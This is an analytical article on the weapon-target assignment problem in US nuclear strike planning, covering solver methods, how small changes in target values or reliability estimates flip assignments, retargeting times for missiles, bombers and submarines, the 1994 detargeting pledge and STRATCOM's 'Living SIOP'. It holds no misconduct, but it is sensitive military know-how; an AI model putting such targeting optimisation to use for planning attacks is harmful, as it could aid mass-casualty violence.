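A problem is NP-complete if its solutions are quick to check and a quick method for solving every case of it could be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-complete problem. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists, but nobody has proved that none does.

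Checking every possible plan is impractical even for small problems. With 20 different weapons and 20 targets, there are 20²⁰ possible assignments, or about 10²⁶. A computer that checked a billion assignments a second would need more than three billion years.

The proof led some designers to settle for approximate methods. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), a Bell Labs paper on President Reagan's proposed missile defence system, gave NP-completeness as the reason for using heuristics, rules that usually find a good answer without guaranteeing the best one. But the proof applies to finding exact answers in the hardest cases. It does not show whether the problems planners face are among those cases, or whether a plan within a fraction of a per cent of the best is also hard to find.

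### How fast computers now solve it

Ahuja and colleagues tested both kinds of method on an ordinary desktop computer in 2003. Their exact methods used branch and bound, in which the program fixes one assignment, such as weapon 1 to target 5, and calculates a limit on how good any plan containing it could be. If a plan already found is at least as good as that limit, the program discards every plan containing that assignment without examining each one. The researchers said no earlier exact method could solve even a problem with 20 weapons and 20 targets.

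Their approximate method builds a good plan and then looks for exchanges of targets that would improve it. Weapon 1 might take over weapon 2's target while weapon 2 takes over weapon 3's, and so on round a chain of up to eight targets. The program stops when no such exchange improves the plan.

| Weapons | Targets | Fastest exact method | Approximate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 327 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
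| 40 | 80 | 0.03 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 80 | 40 | 43,080 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 80 | 80 | 58,477 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| 80 | 160 | 0.06 seconds | 0.22 seconds |

The approximate method found the best plan in four of these five cases and came within 0.0003 per cent of it in the other. For 80 weapons and 80 targets, finding a plan that was practically as good as the best one took a sixth of a second, compared with 16 hours to prove that a plan was the best. That proof does not help a planner whose reliability estimates may be wrong by several percentage points.

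The table also shows that the ratio of weapons to targets can matter more than the size of the problem. When targets greatly outnumber weapons, few targets get a second weapon, so diminishing returns have little effect and the problem is easier. The Phoenix Study's rule of thumb, 2.5 warheads for each aimpoint, puts a nuclear plan among the harder cases. But a real plan may be easier than the tests because a real arsenal has hundreds of weapons of the same type. In the tests, every weapon had its own random chance of success against each target, from 0.60 to 0.90, because real data are classified.

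Later exact methods have closed much of the gap. One approach treats a whole set of weapons for one target as a single choice. "Two of type 1 on target A" becomes an item with a known value, which removes the curve from the problem. The program then only has to pick one item for each target without exceeding the stock, but the number of possible items is enormous. *A new exact algorithm for the Weapon-Target Assignment problem* (Lu and Chen, 2021) enumerates them. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) instead generates items as the calculation proceeds. It reports solving problems with 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop, and finding exact answers in seconds to problems that had previously taken hours.

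*A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) describes a machine-learning model that assigns weapons to targets and reportedly outperforms selected exact and heuristic algorithms. An exact method that runs to completion finds the best possible plan, so the model can outperform one only by being faster or in cases where the exact method stopped early. Where conventional methods already come within a thousandth of a per cent of the best plan, a learned model can improve the plan only slightly.

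### One lost weapon

If B's weapon goes out of service in the earlier plan, which put two weapons on A and one each on B and C, the other three still destroy an expected target value of 11.2. Moving one of them to B adds 4.2 and loses 2.1 elsewhere, which raises the total to 13.3, the most three weapons can achieve.

The planner can take that weapon from A or from C. The two plans have the same score under the formula, although their effects would be very different.

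| | Take the weapon from A | Take the weapon from C |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of destroying A | 70% | 91% |
| Chance of destroying B | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of destroying C | 70% | 0% |
| Chance of destroying all three | 34% | 0% |
| Value destroyed if C is worth 2.9 | 13.23 | 13.30 |
| Value destroyed if C is worth 3 | 13.30 | 13.30 |
| Value destroyed if C is worth 3.1 | 13.37 | 13.30 |

The best plan leaves C alone if C is worth 2.9 but strikes it if C is worth 3.1. Both results are correct, and a faster or more sophisticated algorithm would give the same ones. Whoever set the value of C therefore decided whether a weapon would be assigned to it, perhaps without knowing that such a small difference would matter.

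The SIOP planning staff set these target values because the guidance did not include any. They had to turn a President's general instruction about what mattered most into exact numbers before a program could use it. When the program drops a target, a reviewer needs to see those numbers as well as the plan.

Small errors in the probabilities have the same effect. With C worth exactly 3, a success rate of 0.71 favours striking all three targets, while 0.69 favours keeping two weapons on A and leaving C out. Ten test launches a year are too few to distinguish those rates. A shared risk also breaks the tie. Suppose A's two weapons are at one base, which has a 0.9 chance of surviving until launch, and each weapon's overall chance of success is still 0.7. The pair then has an 86 per cent chance of destroying A instead of 91 per cent. The second weapon adds only 1.56, so the planner should move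 it to C.

The formula also assumes that the value of destroying several targets is the sum of their separate values. If B and C are command posts and either could do the work of both, destroying one achieves little unless the other is also destroyed. Separate values for B and C cannot express this, so a planner would have to assign a value to destroying both, which means more judgements for people to make and more cases for the program to consider.

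### Adding the constraints of a real plan

In the basic formula, any weapon can be assigned to any target at any time. Limits on range and timing are easy to add by having the program rule out pairings where the weapon cannot reach the target or would arrive too late. The weapons are then no longer interchangeable, so the one-at-a-time rule may fail, as it did with X and Y.

Guidance can also set a minimum level of damage for individual targets. Ahuja and colleagues mention limits on how many weapons a target may receive and on its surviving value, and they say their methods can easily handle both. But adding requirements can leave no acceptable plan. Suppose the guidance demands a 90 per cent chance of destroying A and a 70 per cent chance for each of B and C. Four weapons are just enough, so if one drops out, no assignment of the remaining three meets the guidance. A program that only maximises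 total value will still return a plan worth 13.3, and no one will notice the shortfall without checking the targets separately. A program that treats the requirements as binding will instead report that there is no solution.

Missiles that carry several warheads create a different difficulty, because all the warheads on one missile must go to targets within its reach. Suppose the four weapons in the example are warheads on two missiles, two on each, and a missile can cover A and C together but not B with either. To cover B, one missile must then use both its warheads on it. The best total falls from 15.4 to 14.56, even if the warheads still fail independently.

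Timing between weapons is harder to include. Whether a bomber's route is safe depends on when and where other weapons explode, so the acceptability of one assignment depends on many others. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with interceptors. Choosing assignments and flight paths together is too slow for real-time use at realistic scales, so practical systems choose assignments first, using simplified scores, and handle guidance separately. The SIOP similarly separated allocation from application. This separation makes the calculation manageable, but the allocation that scores best may have no workable set of missions.

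A program that counts only damage will keep weapons in reserve only if it is told to. Some versions of the formula require it to use every weapon, while others allow it to hold some back, as the blog post *Missile Defense is NP-Complete* notes. Even when allowed to hold some back, it will use the entire stock, because an extra weapon adds expected damage as long as it has any chance of destroying a target of some value. In the example, a fifth weapon would add 1.26 and a sixth 0.63, so the program would use both. This bias towards using more weapons matters in a field with a history of excess targeting.

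Planners can counter it by fixing the size of the reserve in advance or by giving each weapon a cost. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* adds cost as a second objective and looks for the set of plans in which no one can reduce the cost without also reducing the damage. For the three targets above, using one to five weapons gives this list:

| Weapons used | Value destroyed | Gain from the last weapon |
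|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 15.4 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 16.66 | 1.26 |

An official who sees the whole list can consider whether the last weapon is worth using or would be more useful in reserve, a choice that a single "best plan" would not show.

A planning program can limit collateral damage with a cap or a penalty. A cap rejects any plan whose estimated civilian harm exceeds a set amount, while a penalty reduces a plan's value for the harm it would cause. If the strike on C adds 2.1 and the program deducts 2.2 for civilian harm, C drops out of the four-weapon plan, and its weapon goes to B, where it adds 1.26. If an analyst then raises C's value from 3 to 5, the strike is worth 3.5 − 2.2 = 1.3, and C returns to the plan. A cap that ruled out the strike would have done so whatever C's value. Reviewers of the software therefore need to know which method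 it uses, because with a penalty, a change to the target values alone can reverse a decision about protecting civilians.

### Charging for each change

When planners reoptimise a plan already in force, the work of changing it matters as well as the new plan's value. Someone must build, check and load a new mission for every changed assignment. The basic formula leaves out this work because it does not include the weapons' previous targets.

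The four identical weapons are numbered 1 to 4, with 1 and 2 assigned to target A, 3 to B and 4 to C. If weapon 3 drops out, the simplest repair is to move weapon 2 to B. Another is to move weapon 1 to B, weapon 2 to C and weapon 4 to A. Both plans have a value of 13.3, since the weapons are identical and each target still has one, but the second changes all three remaining assignments instead of one. A program that doesn't take the old plan into account could produce either.

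The remedy is to subtract a penalty for each change:

score = value destroyed − penalty × number of changed assignments

Even a tiny penalty eliminates the pointless reshuffle, and a larger one also rejects changes that bring a small benefit. Suppose one revision changes a single assignment and is worth 13.3, while another changes three and is worth 13.7. With a penalty of 0.1 per change, they score 13.2 and 13.4, so the program chooses the larger revision. With a penalty of 0.3, they score 13.0 and 12.8, so it chooses the smaller one. If the penalty exceeds 2.1, the program will not move even one weapon to cover B, because doing so gains only 2.1.

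The size of the penalty is therefore another judgement that determines which plan results. In principle it should reflect the work and risk of error that each change brings, which may differ between a bomber and a missile, or between a spare weapon and one whose reassignment would leave another target uncovered. Planners can also forbid some changes, for instance to protect a "stable nucleus" of assignments. Both approaches tend to leave the plan suboptimal by the original formula. The gap may grow over many revisions, because each starts from the compromises of the last, so planners would still need to compare the current plan with one built from scratch from time to time.

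### Assigning weapons in stages

Everything so far concerns the static problem, in which the planner knows all the targets and commits all the weapons at once. In the dynamic version, the planner uses some weapons, observes the results and then decides what to do with the rest.

With two of the identical weapons and only targets A and B, a planner who commits both at once should send one to each, for an expected value of 11.2. A planner who can wait sends the first to A, then sends the second to B if the first succeeds or to A again if it fails. The expected value is 7 + (0.7 × 4.2) + (0.3 × 7), or 12.04. The extra 0.84 comes from knowing the first weapon's result before assigning the second. This advantage shrinks and may disappear if the observation is unreliable or comes too late, as could happen in a nuclear war if sensors and communications were damaged.

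Most work on the dynamic problem concerns defence. In *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, Hosein and Athans consider a defender who allocates interceptors in stages to limit the damage to valuable assets. In *Efficient Decision Makings for Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2010) maximise the total value of the assets that survive all the stages, under four categories of constraint. A defender often must work in stages because the attacking missiles do not all appear at once.

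Callero's Stanford thesis, *An Adaptive Command and Control System Utilizing Heuristic Learning Processes* (1967), explains why the best immediate choice can prove to be a mistake. For example, two defensive missile sites can engage a missile heading for city A, but only one of them also covers cities B and C. Using that site immediately improves A's protection, because the other site can still fire if the first shot misses, but it uses up interceptors that B and C may need minutes later.

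An exact solution would require probabilities for everything the attacker might do next, which Callero considered an "unsurmountable obstacle". He wrote a program that scored each possible allocation by how much it would weaken the defence as a whole and picked the one with the lowest score. After each simulated attack, the program adjusted the weight it gave to each factor, and its decisions improved with practice. This was machine learning applied to nuclear war almost 60 years ago. Its main weakness was that it learned from attacks people had invented and could not be tested against a real one, a problem that would be hard to avoid today.

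Planning a SIOP attack option was close to the static problem, since planners fixed the assignments long before any order to carry them out. PD-59 called for choosing new targets during a war, which moved the task towards the dynamic problem. Repeating a static calculation every few hours would only partly solve that problem, because each run would make the best use of the weapons left at that moment without allowing for what planners might need them for in the next run.

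### Was the solver ever the bottleneck?

Published evidence on computing time in US strategic planning is scarce, but *Optimal deployment of a weapons arsenal*, by Glover and his co-authors, gives some from the late 1980s. The model they built for Strategic Air Command assigned weapons in "bundles", which would fit missiles with several warheads. One weapon in each bundle had to strike a central target, and the others went to targets within reach of it. Because the model allowed at most one weapon per target, there were no diminishing returns from adding weapons to the same target, and the problem was close to linear, though still very large.

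The biggest test had 200 bundles, 2,400 possible targets and almost a million variables. In under a minute, an IBM 4381 mainframe found a plan within 1 per cent of the best possible. Tests of half that size took 11 to 16 seconds. If the time had grown fivefold with each further doubling in size, a problem with 1,600 missiles, about as many as the United States had in 1991, would have taken around two hours.

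The planning cycle then lasted 18 months, or about 13,000 hours, so a hundred of those two-hour runs would have taken less than 2 per cent of it. The comparison is rough, because the model left out the timing of explosions and could not assign two weapons to one target, and GAO did not separate computing time from the rest of the work. Still, each run would have had to take more than 30 times as long for a hundred runs to fill half the cycle.

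The record of SIOP-63 points to other causes, since the staff still had to deal with timing conflicts, new targets and fallout limits after matching forces to targets. Computers were far weaker then, and people designed the missions by hand, so better software could have saved much time. Most of the saving would have come from building and checking missions faster, and less from solving the assignment formula faster.

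Missile defence has tighter time limits than attack planning, because an interceptor that launches a minute late may be useless. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) says that weapon-target assignment typically needs a solution within a few seconds. Speed records set for missile defence are weak evidence that the same software would shorten the revision of a war plan.

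A fast solver can also show planners which assignments depend on their estimates. If one run takes a minute, they can repeat it with C worth 2.9 or 3.1, with a reliability of 0.69 or 0.71, and with different penalties for change. Assignments that stay the same in every run do not depend on which of these values they use. If a weapon moves between A and C, the formula cannot settle where it should go, and planners can take the decision to someone with the authority to say how much C matters.

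## Getting new targets to missiles and bombers

When planners settle on a new allocation, the missiles and aircraft still hold their old missions. Planning staffs must turn the allocation into orders for each base, and the bases must prepare the weapons and crews. Jackson (1982), in *Dynamic Retargeting for U.S. Strategic Forces*, a RAND Corporation study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, noted that people usually counted only the last part of this work as retargeting. His own definition began with the event that prompts a change and included leaders deciding what to do, staffs writing and distributing the orders, and units getting ready.

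Additional target changes lengthen some of these steps more than others. Bases can work in parallel, so 100 changes spread over ten bases may take little longer than ten changes at one. But the orders come from a few central staffs, and Jackson expected the time those staffs need to rise with the total number of changes.

### Land-based missiles: from tapes to cables

A missile's guidance computer needs the locations of the launch point and the target, and data on how the missile performs. Engineers know the launch point of a missile in a silo years ahead, so crews can load all the data in peacetime. Each missile can store data for a few targets. Selecting one of them is quick, but any other target requires new data. Jackson calls the selection "reprogramming" and the loading of new data "retargeting", so readers of documents from that period have to check which one a quoted time refers to.

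A team had to visit the silo to change the target of one of the first Minuteman missiles, which the Air Force deployed in the early 1960s. According to *ICBM Command and Control*, a history by Adkins, an Air Force major, the team had to turn the missile itself because the guidance system had to line up with a fixed reference for north. Headquarters staff in Omaha prepared a tape of new target data, which a team exchanged for the old one at the silo, according to *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, an article on the history website Nuclear Companion. According to the article, the work took 16 to 24 hours for one missile and 45 days for the whole force.

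For a force of 1,000 missiles, those figures imply 15 to 22 teams working round the clock, so the number of trained people limited how fast missiles could be retargeted. This became a problem in the 1970s, when demand for more limited options added targets that a given missile might not have in its memory.

The Minuteman II had a more capable guidance computer, which made remote retargeting possible. In 1973 the Air Force began installing the Command Data Buffer, first at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. With it, headquarters could send a new target to the missile wing or the launch crew. A computer calculated the flight data, and the launch control centre sent them to the missile, by buried cable in most squadrons. A second control centre compared the data during the transfer. If the two versions differed, the transfer stopped and the crews had to find out why.

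Retargeting one missile under this system took 25 minutes, according to Nuclear Companion, which also cites an Air Force estimate of 20.5 hours for a force of 500. These figures are consistent because the squadrons worked in parallel, but each could retarget only one of its 50 missiles at a time, which would take just under 21 hours.

The time for a partial revision therefore depended on how the changes were spread among squadrons. Ten changes in ten different squadrons could take 25 minutes, while ten in one squadron would take more than four hours. An allocation program that applies the same penalty to every changed assignment would penalize both revisions equally. If speed matters, the penalty should rise with the number of changes already queued for the same squadron.

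In peacetime the staff worked well within this limit. Jackson reports that the control centres sent the new data to the missiles about 14 days before a new SIOP took effect, and that the missiles in each squadron then switched to it together at a set time. Loading early and switching late reduces the danger of a half-revised plan, since the old plan stays usable until the whole of the new one is in place. Loading time mattered little for the yearly revision, because the 20.5 hours amounted to less than 0.2 per cent of the 18-month planning cycle, but faster loading was valuable for changes at short notice.

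### The Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting programme

The next improvement came in the mid-1990s, when the Air Force installed new consoles in the launch control centres under the Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) programme. *Rapid Execution And Combat Targeting System*, an article on a Minuteman history website, says one aim was to retarget missiles against the mobile Soviet SS-24 and SS-25. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)* puts the cost at $650 million and reports that tasks that had taken 30 or 40 minutes with the Command Data Buffer would take only a few. *The Minuteman III legacy*, by an Air Force officer, Payne, confirms that REACT "significantly shortened" retargeting but gives no number.

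| Method | One missile | Whole force | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to silos, before the 1970s | 16 to 24 hours | 45 days | Nuclear Companion |
| Command Data Buffer, from 1973 | 25 minutes | 20.5 hours for 500 missiles | Nuclear Companion; the whole-force figure is an Air Force estimate |
| Command Data Buffer | 30 to 40 minutes | Not given | Federation of American Scientists |
| REACT, from the mid-1990s | A few minutes | Not given | Federation of American Scientists |

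The table is accurate enough for order-of-magnitude comparisons. The oldest figures come from a secondary account, and the two estimates for the Command Data Buffer may cover slightly different tasks. At "a few minutes" per missile, retargeting a squadron of 50 under REACT would take two or three hours, but that is a guess, because the sources do not show that crews still retargeted missiles one at a time.

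According to Adkins, REACT automated and sped up the work of the older consoles without changing the network behind them. When he wrote, some time after September 2005, the cable still carried 1.3 kilobits a second. If REACT cut the time from half an hour to a few minutes over the same cable, most of the earlier delay must have come from calculation and the crew's own work. Adkins thought any further large gain would require a better network.

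A faster console is also of limited use against a mobile target. Suppose a launcher moves at 40 kilometres an hour from the moment a satellite sees it. If retargeting takes 35 minutes and the missile's flight takes 30, the launcher could be 43 kilometres away when the warhead arrives. Cutting retargeting to five minutes reduces that distance to 23 kilometres, and eliminating it entirely still leaves 20. These numbers are invented, and they exclude the time people need to identify the launcher and decide what to do, which could easily exceed the 30 minutes saved.

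### The 1994 detargeting pledge

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced in January 1994 that by 30 May they would no longer keep their strategic missiles targeted. In the statement, published in the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), they described this as the first time in nearly half a century that the two countries would not operate their nuclear forces day to day as if they were adversaries.

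The United States carried out the pledge differently depending on the missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two types of Trident submarine missile and the land-based Peacekeeper held no target data. The Minuteman III had an older computer that needed a constant reference for alignment, so the Air Force set its targets in the open ocean.

Detargeting undid only the reprogramming step of revising the war plan. Planners could keep their target lists, their allocation and the calculated missions, so reversing it required no new planning. Experts told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the United States could aim its missiles at Russia again within 15 minutes. The Federation of American Scientists puts the time at "seconds to minutes". General Igor Sergeyev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said on American television in January 1995 that he could retarget and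 launch most of his weapons "in a matter of minutes" (interview quoted by Waller (1997) in *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative (House, 1997)*).

Fifteen minutes is hard to reconcile with the Air Force's estimate of 20.5 hours for loading 500 missiles, since most of the force did not yet have REACT in 1994. The experts may have meant a single missile, or they may have assumed that the missiles kept their former targets in memory, so that crews only had to select them. Either way, the fastest published times probably describe a return to known targets, so they do not show how quickly the force could take on new ones.

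The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers Confusing Detargeting Pledge* (1997) reports critics' arguments that nobody could verify the pledge and that it had no practical military significance because both sides could quickly reverse it. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* agreed that outsiders had not been allowed to check the new settings. But it argued that detargeting still gave some protection against accidental war, because if the Russian government lost control of a weapon, it would be better if the weapon was not already aimed at the United States.

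The pledge could therefore reduce the harm from some accidents, but it did almost nothing to hinder a government that had decided to attack, including one acting on a false warning. It would have mattered more militarily 30 years earlier. If a team had needed to visit every American missile with a tape, retargeting the force would have taken weeks, and the other side might have noticed. Both countries had since removed that delay by automating the work.

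Yeltsin extended the pledge to all NATO members in May 1997. He first appeared to promise to remove the warheads, but his aides quickly corrected this to a change of targeting. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the Russians were to replace the targeting programs with "zero flight missions". Military experts again pointed out that most modern missiles could be retargeted in minutes or even seconds.

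### Sentinel

The Minuteman III is still the only American land-based strategic missile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *LGM-30 Minuteman III* lists 400 of them, each with a single warhead since 2014. It describes the missile as more than 40 years past its planned service life. The Air Force expected the missile to start falling below readiness standards as early as 2026. Northrop Grumman is developing its replacement, the Sentinel.

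Adkins describes what the Air Force wanted from a successor two decades ago, when it was considering a "Minuteman IV" in the existing silos. A study finished in September 2005 compared upgrading the old cable to carry more than 256 kilobits a second with laying a new fibre-optic cable or building a radio network. With fibre, the Air Force could have sent retargeting data to an entire wing in a fraction of a second, and Adkins thought a modern network could allow retargeting "in real time". The main obstacle was the cost of replacing the three wings' 32,443 miles of buried cable, around $2 billion in 1999 dollars.

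The Air Force did not build the Minuteman IV, so these are not specifications for Sentinel, but they show what a new network could contribute. It would almost eliminate data transmission time and might end the queue within each squadron, but planners would still have to calculate the missions and somebody would have to check them. An official claim that Sentinel can be retargeted in seconds would raise the same questions as the older figures: whether it refers to one missile or all of them, whether the target was already stored, and when the timing began.

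Having only one warhead on each Air Force missile also makes retargeting simpler than it was during the Cold War. If the Air Force adds warheads, replacing one of a missile's targets could mean replacing the others too, since all of them must be within the missile's reach.

### Why bombers take longer

A bomber needs a route through defended airspace and a crew that has prepared for it. Jackson, who interviewed Air Force officers, reports that around 1980 the central staff supplied each mission with a flight plan to the landing base, a less detailed plan for the journey home, checkpoints for correcting the navigation system of the short-range missiles on board, and instructions on where and when to use jamming equipment. It also supplied pictures of the targets and checkpoints, some of them simulated radar images. The material for a whole wing of B-52s filled a couple of filing cabinets.

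A new target can change nearly all of a bomber's plan. Suppose a bomber has to fly 9,000 kilometres from its last refuelling to its landing base and has enough fuel for 10,000. If its new target is 800 kilometres farther away, the trip out and back grows by 1,600 kilometres to 10,600, which is 600 more than its fuel allows. Planners have to find another tanker, move the refuelling point or choose a different landing base. At 800 kilometres an hour, the bomber also reaches the target an hour later than planned, so they must check again that it will not fly into another weapon's explosion. If they take a tanker from a second bomber, that bomber needs a new plan too.

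The staff must also keep the aircraft within its physical limits. U.S. Strategic Command's (1994) requirements for its planning software mention range, weight, flight profile and bank angle. An allocation program that represents the bomber by a single probability of success will not detect violations of these limits.

Bombers may need new plans even if their targets stay the same. Jackson thought the most likely reason for urgent retargeting in normal peacetime was an improvement in Soviet air defences that made some missions too likely to fail. If the change affected only one target, planners could probably ignore it. But it might affect every target on a bomber's route, and other bombers that relied on that bomber for support. Planners could respond with a new route, more jamming or a different target, and each choice might force changes in several other missions. Jackson wrote that choosing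 between these options would "not necessarily be a trivial matter" even with every planning office working normally.

Strategic Air Command could save time by preparing part of a bomber's mission in advance. For strikes outside the SIOP, it normally divided the crew's folder in two. The route part covered the flight from the bomber's base to the start of low-level flight, and from the end of low-level flight to the landing base. The strike part covered the low-level flight itself, including the target. Staff could reuse the route part for any target in the same area, but they could complete the strike part only when they knew the target.

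### Changing the target of a bomber in flight

Commanders have hours to send a bomber a new target while it is in flight. But the bomber can reach fewer targets as the flight goes on, because it is burning fuel and may already have passed its tanker. If an order for a more distant target arrives after the last refuelling, planners have to arrange an extra tanker along the remaining route, accept a nearer landing base or leave the target to another weapon.

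The crew is also limited by what it has on board. Before a B-52 took off with short-range attack missiles, ground staff normally loaded target data from a special tape into the aircraft's computer. The crew then passed the targets to the missiles during the final run. The crew could handle a target on the tape more easily than one for which it had no data, pictures or planned approach. Digital files and radio links can replace the tape and the paper, but the crew still has to study the new approach while flying, with less time to notice a mistake than on the ground.

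### Submarines

Submarine missiles avoid much of the loading problem because they carry no target data in peacetime. A submarine's launch point changes, so its fire control system, the computer that prepares the missiles, combines the submarine's position with the target data only after a decision to launch. The planning staff supplies the targets, grouped so that one missile can reach all those assigned to it. Around 1980 it sent them on disk packs for the Poseidon missile and on cassettes for the Trident. Jackson considered the delay negligible if a new target was within range and already on a Trident cassette. Submarines thus had the most flexible weapons for targets already on board. Targets missing from the cassettes were harder to add because the data had to reach a vessel that was trying to stay hidden. In July 1985 the Navy started planning a dedicated retargeting system that would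 handle such targets better. It approved the system in 1995 and began to deploy it in October 2003, according to Nuclear Companion.

### Where the delays come from

Published retargeting times often leave out some of the work. U.S. Strategic Command's 1994 requirements for crisis planning covered only the time needed to complete the plan, not the time to approve it, send it to the forces or do the detailed planning at the bases. Adding such a planning time to a loading time of "a few minutes" can give a total well below the actual time from a decision to a ready weapon, even if both figures are accurate.

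| Cause of delay | Missiles in silos | Bombers | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Calculating flight data for the new target | Finding a route, matching bombers with tankers, checking timings against other missions | Faster mission-planning software; a faster allocation program affects only the step before this |
| Communications | Sending the orders and loading the data, one missile at a time in each squadron under the Command Data Buffer | Sending the new mission to the base or to an aircraft in flight | Faster links and loading several missiles at once |
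| Physics | Turning the early Minuteman to face its target; about half an hour of flight for any missile | Fuel, range and hours of flight | Choosing a weapon that is closer or faster |
| Human checking | Approving the change and investigating any mismatch in the data | Reviewing the effects on other missions; the crew's study of the route and target | More trained staff, better displays, or fewer checks at the price of more undetected errors |

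## What planners required of faster planning software

In the 1980s US officials wanted to be able to attack targets that moved and to make new attack plans once a nuclear war had begun, but a plan that took 18 months to build allowed neither. GAO's *Countervailing Strategy Demands Revision of Strategic Force Acquisition Plans* warned in 1981 that existing and planned resources would not provide everything needed for the flexible, controlled use of nuclear weapons that official strategy now required. The study *Strategic target planning* also suggested that targeting theory had moved ahead of what planners could put into practice, and proposed better communications for rapid retargeting and more detailed intelligence on targets.

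### Targets that move

The Defense Department used the term "relocatable target" for anything it expected to move in a crisis or war, such as a mobile missile launcher, a command post on a train or a bomber sent to another airfield. Around 1986 it gave President Reagan's staff a first report on attacking Soviet targets of this kind. In an accompanying memorandum, *Relocatable Targets*, Douglass wrote that two Pentagon officials had told him privately that the report's vagueness embarrassed them. He explained that any lasting solution would be very expensive and that nobody had yet assessed it properly.

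The released parts of the report explain why these targets are hard to plan for. Some would split up as well as move; units with the road-mobile SS-25 missile, for example, could divide into groups of three missiles or fewer. A base with nine launchers might therefore need one aimpoint in peacetime but three or more in a crisis, at places nobody has identified yet.

The Department distinguished predictable targets from unpredictable ones. If bombers from one base can disperse only to four known airfields, planners can prepare missions against all four in peacetime. They then need either enough weapons for every airfield or a timely report of which ones the bombers have used. Mobile missiles can be in a virtually unlimited number of positions, so planners cannot complete a mission until somebody finds the launcher.

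Faster retargeting matters more against these targets than the reduction in distance alone would indicate. In the earlier example, it cut the distance a launcher could cover before the warhead arrived from 43 kilometres to 23. If the launcher can drive in any direction, the area where it might be shrinks by a larger proportion, from about 5,900 square kilometres to 1,700.

The Department saw "no quick fix" and listed rapid replanning as one of several needs, along with better intelligence collection, near-real-time merging of intelligence from different sources, faster delivery of target data to the forces, and better weapons and reconnaissance. The Air Force had already demonstrated a faster way to replan and retarget Minuteman missiles. But the sensors that could supply target locations in real time could search only limited areas, so planners would often have had no new locations to use.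 The Air Force planned to have B-52 crews search known operating areas for SS-25s by eye in daylight. The SIOP revision due that October was to assign the first weapons specifically to relocatable targets, in what the Secretary of Defense called a very limited number.

Douglass also pointed out that US analysts rated Soviet mobile missiles as very survivable but similar American systems as not very survivable. If one of those judgements was wrong, the United States was either giving up on targets it could hit or underestimating how many of its own mobile missiles would survive an attack. Better planning software would not have corrected the error, because it would have relied on the same judgements.

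*Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, a later article on intelligence and nuclear strategy, argues that the United States developed substantial abilities to track submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, and that most analysts have underrated these abilities. If so, fast replanning against Soviet mobile missiles had more value than the 1986 report implies, because an accurate location is useful only until the target moves again. Blair, Carns and Vitto (2004) were less optimistic in *Future Strategic Strike Forces*, a report for the Pentagon's Defense Science Board on the next 30 years. They expected adversaries to move and hide the things they valued most, and judged that the forces then planned could threaten few of them.

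### Replanning after an attack

In a RAND study of urgent retargeting, Jackson compared six situations: normal peacetime, a crisis, a regional war, a limited Soviet nuclear strike, a general nuclear war fought with prepared plans, and the operations that would follow it. He found significant problems only in the last two. In the other four, the planning staffs would be undamaged and working normally, and the need for new targets would usually be less urgent.

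In a general war, an attack might destroy the headquarters in Omaha that selected targets, sorted them by type of weapon and wrote the orders. The surviving missiles and bombers would still need targets, so the forces would need copies of the software and data somewhere else, people trained to use them, and a way to learn which targets were still standing.

RAND also suggested that planners prepare sets of related targets, called target building blocks, in peacetime so that leaders could combine them into new attack options in a crisis. But more options also meant more targets missing from the missiles' memories, the concern that prompted Jackson's study. Experts cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strategic Forces at the Brink of START* still described faster retargeting as a capability of future forces.

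### The Living SIOP

In autumn 1992 STRATCOM's commander ordered a review of the Strategic War Planning System (SWPS), the software that produced the SIOP. The system dated from the 1960s, and programmers had modified it repeatedly as forces and guidance changed. The reviewers asked national leaders' staffs and military units what they needed, tested the existing system and its modernisation plan against those needs, and compared possible new processes, programs and databases. They finished in October 1993, and Admiral H. G. Chiles, then STRATCOM's commander, issued the resulting requirements in December 1994.

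Most of the numbers in U.S. Strategic Command's requirements are still secret. In the public copy, the sections on the threat and on the old system's shortcomings are redacted or illegible, as are most of the tables, including the lists of performance targets, plan-quality factors and planning products. The readable text also lacks the paragraphs on bombers and tankers. The remaining text and table notes still show much of how the command wanted planning to work.

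The main change was to stop treating every revision as part of a new yearly plan. Under what STRATCOM called the "Living SIOP", the size of a revision would determine how much of the plan the staff rebuilt.

| Process | What would trigger it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Small changes to the targets | An air base closes |
| Revision | A major change in forces, or a plan that has become inefficient | The Air Force retires a type of missile |
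| New plan | A major change in guidance | A President wants options with a different purpose |

STRATCOM and the Joint Staff would negotiate which process to use for a given change. The staff would revise a plan once it became too inefficient, to keep many small repairs from adding up to a poor plan. STRATCOM therefore required the software to calculate how changes affected the plan's efficiency and objectives. The released text does not show how inefficient a plan had to become before the staff revised it.

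To save time, planners would also carry over a "stable nucleus" of assignments, the pairings of weapons and targets that historically had not changed much from one plan to the next. If a plan had 2,000 assignments and 1,500 belonged to the nucleus, the staff would have to rework only 500. This method is less flexible than penalizing each changed assignment, because it keeps the nucleus fixed no matter how much a change might improve the plan.

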